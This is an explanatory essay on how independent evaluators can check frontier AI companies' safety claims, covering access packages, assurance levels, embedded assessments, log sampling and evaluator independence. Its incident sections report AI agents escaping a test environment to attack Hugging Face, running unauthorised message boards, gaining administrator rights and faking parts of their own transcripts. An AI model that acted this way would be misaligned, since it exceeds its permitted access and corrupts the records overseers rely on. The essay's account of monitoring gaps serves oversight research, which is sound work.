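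The researchers also trained probes to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any inner layers scored 0.90 on average. With access to one inner layer, probes scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Access to further layers added almost nothing. But on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access lowered the score.

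The models in the first two tasks were tiny, the lies came from a benchmark, and better methods might get more out of the same access. Still, the results are a good reason to ask what a claim is about before asking for the weights, and not to rely on white-box access to detect lies.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy distinguishes three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. The information covers training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the company's own test results and its safety measures. A company can disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount about each of these.

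A developer might claim that it removed virology papers from its training data. Minimal disclosure would be a list of excluded topics, which only repeats the claim in more detail. Substantial disclosure adds the developer's estimate of how much unwanted material got past the filters. Only comprehensive disclosure, which includes letting the evaluator query the dataset under controlled conditions, could show that the developer is wrong. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had gone beyond the minimal level for training data, so outsiders largely had to take such claims on trust. Disclosure about test results can be limited too. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is more useful than no disclosure but also needs to be verified.

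The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or find out whether a test failed because of the model or because of a bug in the test.

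More time can make other access useful, and other access can partly make up for a lack of time. An evaluator with only a few days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents, while token probabilities help when time is short because they give precise results from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one aspect of access can generally replace another. Even with the full training data, an evaluator would find it very hard to detect some backdoors by querying alone.

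Goyal and colleagues are more hopeful about such trades. They suggest that a company unwilling to open its model might offer more queries or computing power instead. Their results support this suggestion for the fairness task but not for catching a developer that swaps answers.

Charnock and colleagues use their taxonomy to suggest three access packages, each lasting at least 20 business days. AL1 combines black-box access with mostly basic information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests, and is meant for a model with significantly greater abilities. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and is meant for a model whose release may depend on the result. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies.

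### Reviewing what the company did

By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party check whether a company does what its framework promises. Judging whether those promises would keep people safe needs a different review.

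The reviewer first needs a measurable version of each promise. Grading the framework's sentences directly takes little work, but a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback" could mean a month of expert review or one email. The company can instead list controls, which are specific actions that the reviewer can mark as done or not done. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The controls include assigning two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls.

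Controls make a review more consistent but can also make it shallower. A company could hold every quarterly meeting without anyone looking at new evidence, and the reviewer would still mark every box "yes". The reviewer can also grade how well developed each process is, from improvised to continuously improved. This captures more but takes more work to set up.

The reviewer can draw on the same four kinds of source as an internal audit: structural, procedural, operational and technical. To learn who approved a release, the reviewer needs approval emails and request tickets, and probably a walkthrough, in which staff take the reviewer through a process from start to finish. Homewood and colleagues suggest structural sources alone, such as policies and organisation charts, for a minimalist review; procedural sources and staff interviews for a more ambitious one; and all four kinds for a comprehensive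 one. A minimalist review is a weak test of the committee claim because the reviewer can't tell from a policy requiring approval whether anybody followed it.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Despite their similar names, AL1 to AL3 describe only what an evaluator receives.

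| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with reasoning and logits; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
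| AAL-2: moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
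| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; also hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

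"We trained no other model of this size" is one of the hardest claims to check. An AAL-2 auditor receives records of how the company allocated its computing power but largely has to trust that they are complete. At AAL-3, the auditor can account for the computing in enough detail to rule out a large secret training run. If the company has had only an AAL-1 audit, others still have to take the claim on trust. The claim that a monitor read 99% of sessions is easier to check, and an AAL-2 audit could probably test it if the auditors choose which parts of the company's systems to sample.

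Brundage and colleagues are particularly worried about audits that are right about what they examined but misleading about the company. For example, an auditor might find a public chatbot well controlled while staff use an internal version with broader permissions. Or an auditor might test a system accurately in March, before the company connects it to a powerful new tool in April. Higher levels reduce these errors by widening the audit from one system to the whole company and by monitoring for changes.

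### Working inside the company

An embedded assessment is one way to get this broader view. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe it as employee-like access for independent evaluators, typically in the developer's offices. The evaluators gather evidence through three channels:

- *Infrastructure:* monitoring systems, internal models, training environments and the sandboxes that are supposed to contain agents. Evaluators can test these directly.
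- *Personnel:* interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messages.
- *Documentation:* agent logs, incident reports, safety cases and unredacted versions of published reports.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of internal agents and found weaknesses that documents alone would not have shown.

Evaluators inside a company can also follow a model through training, which may reveal changes that the finished model doesn't show. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of written reasoning that mentioned possibly being in a test rose from 2% early in one stage of training to over 20% later. An evaluator with access to only the finished model could not have seen that rise or looked for the training tasks behind it.

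Charnock and colleagues recommend access parity for embedded evaluators, which means that they can see what the developer's own staff doing comparable work can see. Those staff are internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who work on keeping models to their intended goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Apollo's agreed access at OpenAI was narrower.

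Parity is a useful rule because a company can't easily call a document too sensitive for an evaluator if its own analysts open it every day. But parity limits the evaluator to what the internal risk team can see, so if that team doesn't know about a separate computing cluster, the evaluator won't learn of it either. Charnock and colleagues therefore add that the company should grant requests for further relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator.

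The parties also have to agree on when the assessment happens and how long it lasts. A visit of fixed length is the easiest to plan, but it's hard to predict how long an unfamiliar system will take to assess. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack but needed six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but a company close to a release date might refuse them.

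Periodic reviews, such as quarterly ones, let evaluators check whether the company has fixed earlier problems, but staff know when a review is coming and can change what the evaluators will find. Unannounced reviews, which are standard in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, make this harder. But they are awkward to arrange when evaluators need vetting and supervision, and they add less when the evidence would be difficult to alter at short notice.

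Event-based reviews start after a trigger, such as a serious incident, a jump in a model's abilities or new permissions for agents. This focuses scarce evaluators on areas where the risk has changed. But often only the company can see the trigger, so evaluators depend on it to tell them.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. There are precedents, such as the two or more resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. Expectations have risen quickly, since even the comprehensive option that Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 involved a review only every 12 months. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that fellow evaluators who are not based at the company review the findings.

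Brundage and colleagues propose matching the audit schedule to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day. This seems easier to staff than a permanent team that reviews everything.

### Is deep access worth the cost?

For most claims, the burdens and risks of deep access may outweigh its benefits. Checking a claim that a minor update made a chatbot slightly more polite, for example, doesn't require inspecting the weights. To provide deep access, the company has to vet evaluators, supply equipment and take engineers away from other work. Some of these costs are the same however small the review is, and Homewood and colleagues warn that they may be too much for smaller companies. There are also few qualified evaluators, and those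 who spend months inside one company have less time for other work. Deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to leak.

But access can be scaled to the stakes. Brundage and colleagues want it to be proportional to the risk and to the assurance that readers need, and the packages from Charnock and from Homewood also start small. Companies can also give access to only part of a model. In the lie-detection experiments, nearly all the benefit came from one inner layer, so a developer could share that layer's activations and keep the rest private. For high-stakes claims, shallow access may end up costing more than deeper access. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An earlier assessment might have missed the weakness, but preventing a few such incidents would have covered its cost.

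A harder problem is judging the stakes before the audit begins. If a company gets a shallow review because it says its model is low-risk, auditors may never find out that the company was wrong. The starting level would be better based on facts that outsiders can judge. Under one possible test from Brundage and colleagues, a company counts as one of the most advanced if, in the past year, it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. This test could still miss a powerful model that the company keeps for internal use.

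The evaluator needs the right to request more access when a simple check fails. For example, if the monitor counts 2,000 fewer sessions than the company's computing records show, the evaluator needs to talk to the engineers and see the machines that ran the missing sessions.

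## Checking the records against the systems and the staff

In the monitoring example, the monitoring system lists 10,000 agent sessions and the computing records list 12,000. An evaluator who checks a sample will notice the gap only if the sample comes from the computing records. About 17 of 100 sessions picked at random from those records will be missing from the monitoring system, whereas 100 sessions picked at random from the monitoring system will probably all appear in the computing records.

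Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether all events were recorded (completeness). An occurrence test starts from the record, and at an AI company it could catch a safety review that somebody signed off without holding it. A completeness test starts from the events. Zhao, who recommends running both tests on claims about agents, notes that auditors check completeness by tracing independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the company's books.

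Only the event-to-record test can find a missing record, because a test that starts from the log covers only the entries in it. So the evaluator needs a list of events from a source other than the log.

### Finding a second list

Agents leave traces in systems unrelated to safety. Every session uses processors, so the computing logs should include it, and there may be a bill for the processor time. If an agent contacts another machine, network equipment can log the connection. These records show little about what the agent was doing, but the check only requires evidence that it ran.

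An invoice from an outside cloud supplier is good evidence because the developer can't edit it. Two internal logs are less useful if the same software feeds both, since a session that bypasses the software will be missing from both. The second log may also have gaps. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's observation that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing.

Evaluators can get around this by starting their own agent sessions, because they then know exactly what the monitor should have recorded. However, these sessions test only the routes the evaluators think to try.

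Monitoring can have a serious gap even when its reported coverage is very high. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anyone checking the figure would have needed a list of all the company's agent activity, including tests.

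The same problem affects searches for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet, which could cover only sessions that left a transcript. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office pressed Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts. In one of the break-ins, the model reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Network logs would be a better guide to what the model was connected to than even a complete transcript of that reasoning, which would be a poor one.

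### How many records to check

Evaluators can rarely check everything, so they take a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the records is wrong. A single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are wrong, checking 300 of them will find at least one wrong record with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

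| Share of records that are wrong | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If a fraction *p* of the records are wrong, a reviewer needs to check about 3/*p* of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Finding nothing in 300 checks is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the records are wrong, but very weak evidence that none are. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three in 141,006 test runs, and a random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Sampling works well for checking a claim like "the monitor read 99% of sessions" but poorly for one like "there were no other incidents".

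The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong record they see. If they spot only 70% of the errors in the sample, the 95% falls to about 88%.

A more serious problem is how the evaluator gets the sample. If the developer picks the 300 records, the formula can't be used to draw conclusions about the rest, because the developer may have chosen the tidy ones, even without meaning to.

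Clustered errors don't make a sample less reliable if the evaluator draws each record at random from the whole list. But it is often easier to pick a few days or teams and check many records from each, which can miss the errors entirely. Suppose all the errors fall on one day out of 100. An evaluator who checks 100 records from each of three random days makes 300 checks but has only a 3% chance of picking that day.

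And no sample drawn from a log, however large, can include a session that the log left out.

### Tracing messages at OpenAI

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher then went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about how hard it was to tell whether they had the right records.

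The investigators had transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. For each message, some agent's transcript should have contained the action that wrote it.

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

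If the investigators had checked only the transcripts they were given, they could have read them all carefully and learned nothing about the other 70%. METR did not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything, and searching for obvious signs of a break-in is a natural way to start.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's address, from the relevant tests and dates. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more they could identify the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. METR concluded that it now had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, though sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

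Some of the transcripts had apparently ended early. Others had gaps because the agent's container, the isolated workspace in which it ran, had reset. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but left the agent's messages on the board. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

In the fuller set, the investigators discovered that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, so the recorded command was not always the one that ran. This affected roughly 7% of the transcripts, and an earlier search for deception had missed it. A completeness test would not catch this, because the record exists but is false. The fakes the investigators found were all small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

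The message board also had weaknesses as a second record. By the time OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board but could not rule it out. Comparing the board with the transcripts was a strong check against accidental gaps and careless selection, but because OpenAI supplied both, it would have been a much weaker check against deliberate concealment.

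The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, spread over two and a half weeks. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Still, people could not have read that much material in the time available, so without the agents the investigation would realistically have been much narrower.

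### When the log goes off with the safeguard

At OpenAI, most of the missing transcripts existed and the investigators could request them. Anthropic's contractor gap, which left 133 million exchanges without filters against biological weapons, was harder to detect because the safeguard and its log failed together.

About 50,000 people had access to the models through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. The Next Web reports that a flag meant only for internal use turned off both the filters' blocking and the related logging on those platforms. This went on for eleven months, and nothing reached the people who would normally have reviewed it.

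An auditor could have checked every entry in the filter log without finding the gap. Comparing the total number of exchanges across all platforms with the number the filters had processed would probably have exposed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to include the contractor platforms. Anthropic later admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

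Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

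That is reassuring, but the sampling formula limits how reassuring it is. The figures imply 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 20 of them had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 20 about one time in five. The result also depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar gaps it did not know about, and Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right concern. The company plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it collects logs of all critical AI development in one place and has AI analyse them. This should make comparisons much easier. But a flag that exempts some activity from the central log would create the same problem, so someone would still need to check the log against an independent count.

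### Asking the staff

Comparing two logs can show that sessions are missing, but someone may have to explain why. Interviews are also a good way to learn that practice has drifted from the written procedure. For example, a company's policy may require a person to review every serious alert within an hour. An engineer may simply recite that policy when asked how alerts work, but mention that nobody covers weekends when asked to go through the last three alerts on screen. The evaluator can then check when staff opened past weekend alerts.

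Charnock and colleagues argue that the people who build and run safety systems know a lot that nobody has written down. Meetings also let evaluators see how staff really make decisions about deployment or incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need interviews and complete transcripts, among other things.

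At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Several said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators could not have learned this from the transcripts, because the agreed investigation period began on June 26 and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI had described the earlier boards in a conference talk, which gave the researchers' account some support.

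Staff may also censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see, as Charnock and colleagues warn. An engineer might worry about a promotion or about getting a colleague into trouble, or a company lawyer might have advised answering only the question asked. Staff usually have more reasons to leave out a problem than to invent one, so a reassuring interview deserves less weight than a worrying one. But people also misremember, and some have grudges. An evaluator should check what staff say against the records, and can ask an engineer and a manager the same question separately to see whether their answers match.

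Evaluators also need to choose whom to interview. If one employee in 20 knows about a workaround, a group of nine randomly chosen interviewees has only a 37% chance of including anyone who does. Choosing interviewees by what they work on makes more sense, and a questionnaire can then reach everyone else. Evaluators can also send the company written questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on responses to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of Anthropic's February risk report.

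Internal messages can reveal disagreements that staff might not volunteer. Before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that the decision to raise the stated level of misalignment risk had been "genuinely contested inside the company". A Claude model reviewing a report about Claude models is hardly independent, as the model acknowledged, but an outside evaluator with the same access could also compare a report with the internal records.

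### Arriving without notice

Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may curate documents or influence how staff behave before a scheduled visit. This preparation need not be dishonest, but it means evaluators learn less about how the company normally operates.

Suppose a team switches off a slow monitor one day in ten but keeps it running whenever evaluators are due. Scheduled visits will never find the problem. A visit on a random day has a 10% chance of finding it, and twelve such visits have about a 72% chance. Random visits may also deter the team from switching the monitor off, which would be better than catching the problem afterward.

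Unannounced checks are disruptive, however. Staff have to drop other work at short notice, and Charnock and colleagues note that a company may even need to pause or change a large training run. They expect developers to be less willing to accept such checks voluntarily, which is a drawback while developers can still refuse outside assessments.

Evaluators can get some of the benefit of a spot check with less effort by announcing the visit but not the sample. They could draw the sessions to check and name the people to interview only after they arrive. A spot check also takes much less work to set up if evaluators already work in the building, with vetting and laptops arranged.

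Unannounced checks matter most for things a company can change in a day, such as which monitors are running or how many people answer alerts. To find out whether anyone responds to an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, an evaluator has to trigger one then without warning the team.

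## Deciding who outside the company may look

An evaluator needs the company's permission to use its systems before setting off a test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A journalist is unlikely to get that permission, but a former employee might tell a journalist that nobody answers alerts at weekends. Outsiders differ in what they can see and whose goodwill they need, and both affect what they report.

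The developer usually chooses who gets access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is close to true for a company's internal systems, but "entirely" is an overstatement because academics and journalists test public chatbots without asking permission.

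### The candidates

| Outsider | Can see | Likely to miss | Answers to | Risk of letting them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators the company picks | Whatever the company agrees to, sometimes including internal systems and staff | Problems outside the agreed scope | Their own board and donors | They soften criticism in order to be invited back |
| Auditors the company pays | The records and staff that the contract covers | Whatever the audit criteria leave out | The client, and a professional body if there is one | They go easy on the client to keep the contract |
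| Government bodies | What the law or an agreement gives them, plus classified knowledge of threats | Day-to-day practice, and risks the government of the day discounts | Ministers, legislatures and courts | Political pressure, and company secrets in state hands |
| An industry standards body | Results of the same tests on many companies' models | Weaknesses that all its members share | Its members, unless a regulator supervises it | Rivals learn secrets or agree on easy tests |
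| Vetted academics | Data that bears on an approved question | Fast-moving events and anything outside the question | Their university and funders | Leaks of users' data |
| Downstream deployers | The model at work in their own product | The developer's internal use of AI | Their customers and shareholders | They hide failures that embarrass them too |
| Journalists and civil society | Public products, leaked documents and people who say AI harmed them | Anything that leaves no trace outside the company | Readers, members and donors | They publish a secret or misread a document |
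| The general public | The finished product | The cause of a failure, and everything internal | Nobody in particular | Many poor reports, and some attackers posing as testers |

Deployers are easy to overlook. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes has real notes, doctors who can spot mistakes and a record of what they corrected, so it can check a claim about the model's accuracy on its own patients better than most evaluators could. But it cannot tell whether the developer monitors its own agents.

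Government bodies are useful where the danger involves state secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry group's member AI companies, acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise for tests in classified areas. Government institutes have also started to standardise methods. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes guidance from an international network of such institutes on making evaluations comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

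But a government may not want to check developers' claims closely. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that the Trump administration has made clear it does not believe AI poses the kind of risks the industry warns about. The Federation of American Scientists adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of American federal agencies. Even strong legal powers are of little use if an agency's leaders don't want to use them.

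### What the companies offered

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum supported outside assessment "where appropriate", with timing and depth that depend on the model, the setting, the assessor and the risk. It said outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods to see whether the conclusion holds, or provide additional expertise and staff. A company whose model is far from any dangerous threshold might need outsiders only to confirm its tests.

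Fitting the review to the risk is sensible, but the developer decides what is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. The Forum's third use also differs from the other two, because an expert whom the company hires to design a test is doing the company's work rather than checking it.

Companies made much bolder offers a year later. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI and proposed using embedded evaluators to verify that they had. Krywko reports that Amodei promised the evaluators employee-like access and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

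Six days later, evaluators replied with terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed in a personal capacity. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, among them METR and Transluce. Its five conditions make a useful test of what happened next, because Transluce published the terms of its six-week pilot at OpenAI in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

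| The letter's condition | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control what they write and take no reward that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control. OpenAI pays for computing and must approve each member of the team |
| Companies host several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four |
| Evaluators are open about methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only to protect a short list of interests | Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
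| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It announced no protection from lawsuits |
| Access equals that of highly privileged staff | Transluce gets a handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. It says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access |

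OpenAI's approval of an evaluator's individual staff has a precedent in nuclear inspections. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a company could use this power to keep out its sharpest critics, so an evaluator should at least publish how many people the company turned down and why.

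The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger concession. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they depend on evaluators to learn anything about an internal-only one. The board's committee will receive the full findings, so somebody above management will read them, but the public will not.

The other pilots have limits too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This will discourage engineers from approaching the team about problems they haven't reported to a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no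 standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz thinks the pilots break Altman's promise, but he is still glad of them because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. That seems fair. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which at least helps readers judge how much to discount its findings.

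### Payment, jobs and donors

The letter recommends AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation. Evaluators fill in its checklist and publish it with their findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, co-developed the standard and explains how it applies each part:

- *Access.* SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters, discloses which versions it got and says if they were not enough.
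- *Conflicts of interest.* It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, never on condition of a particular result, and discloses whether they did.
- *Autonomy.* It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text.
- *Transparency.* It reports the tests, tools, settings and results.
- *Sensitive information.* Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.

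SecureBio also takes precautions the standard does not require. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on tasks that others may have seen. If the model does much better on the tasks others may have seen, it may have been trained on them. Companies receive only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

Paying evaluators a fee that doesn't depend on their findings removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but they still have a reason to please it if they hope to be invited back. Unpaid evaluators have the same reason, because access to unreleased models is valuable to a research organisation. A company could respond to a harsh report by inviting someone else the next year, without complaining or breaking any contract, and every other evaluator would notice. Long agreements that don't let a company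 withdraw over a finding it dislikes would help more than a rule about fees.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) offers the most detailed critique of AEF-1 and argues that it has many loopholes. For example, the checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

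This already mattered in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence for this is METR's own disclosure to readers. METR chose to disclose it, though, and a less careful evaluator could have met the standard without doing so.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman does not say it does. The American heart associations that write treatment guidelines are stricter. They let an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product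 join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly keep anyone with ties to a competitor from deciding its conclusions.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

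None of this proves that anyone distorted a finding, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once. But the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in an assessment, and some clearly would. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at AI companies or at organisations with this kind of funding, so banning all of them would leave very few evaluators. Full disclosure, together with some evaluators without these ties, is a more realistic remedy.

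Cooling-off periods restrict where evaluators can work after a review. For a year after supervising a bank, certain senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors also include cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues recommend them mainly to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. To protect evaluators' judgement, the period also has to cover the company under review, since an evaluator who hopes to work there may be less impartial.

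Friendship with the staff can bias evaluators, just as money can. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators would help, but they would have to leave soon after learning details such as where the company's computing clusters are. Replacing half the team each year would preserve some of that knowledge.

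### Letting somebody else choose

Disclosure rules leave the company to decide which outsiders get access. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving that decision to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Because the company would not choose the auditor, the auditor would have no reason to please it in the hope of further work.

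This is probably the cleanest answer to the problem of repeat business, but it has two weaknesses. A developer with something to hide can decline to opt in, and Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary schemes already expose the companies that take part while shielding those that do not. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could face the political pressure that worries the Federation. Random assignment from a public list of accredited auditors would leave officials less room for favouritism.

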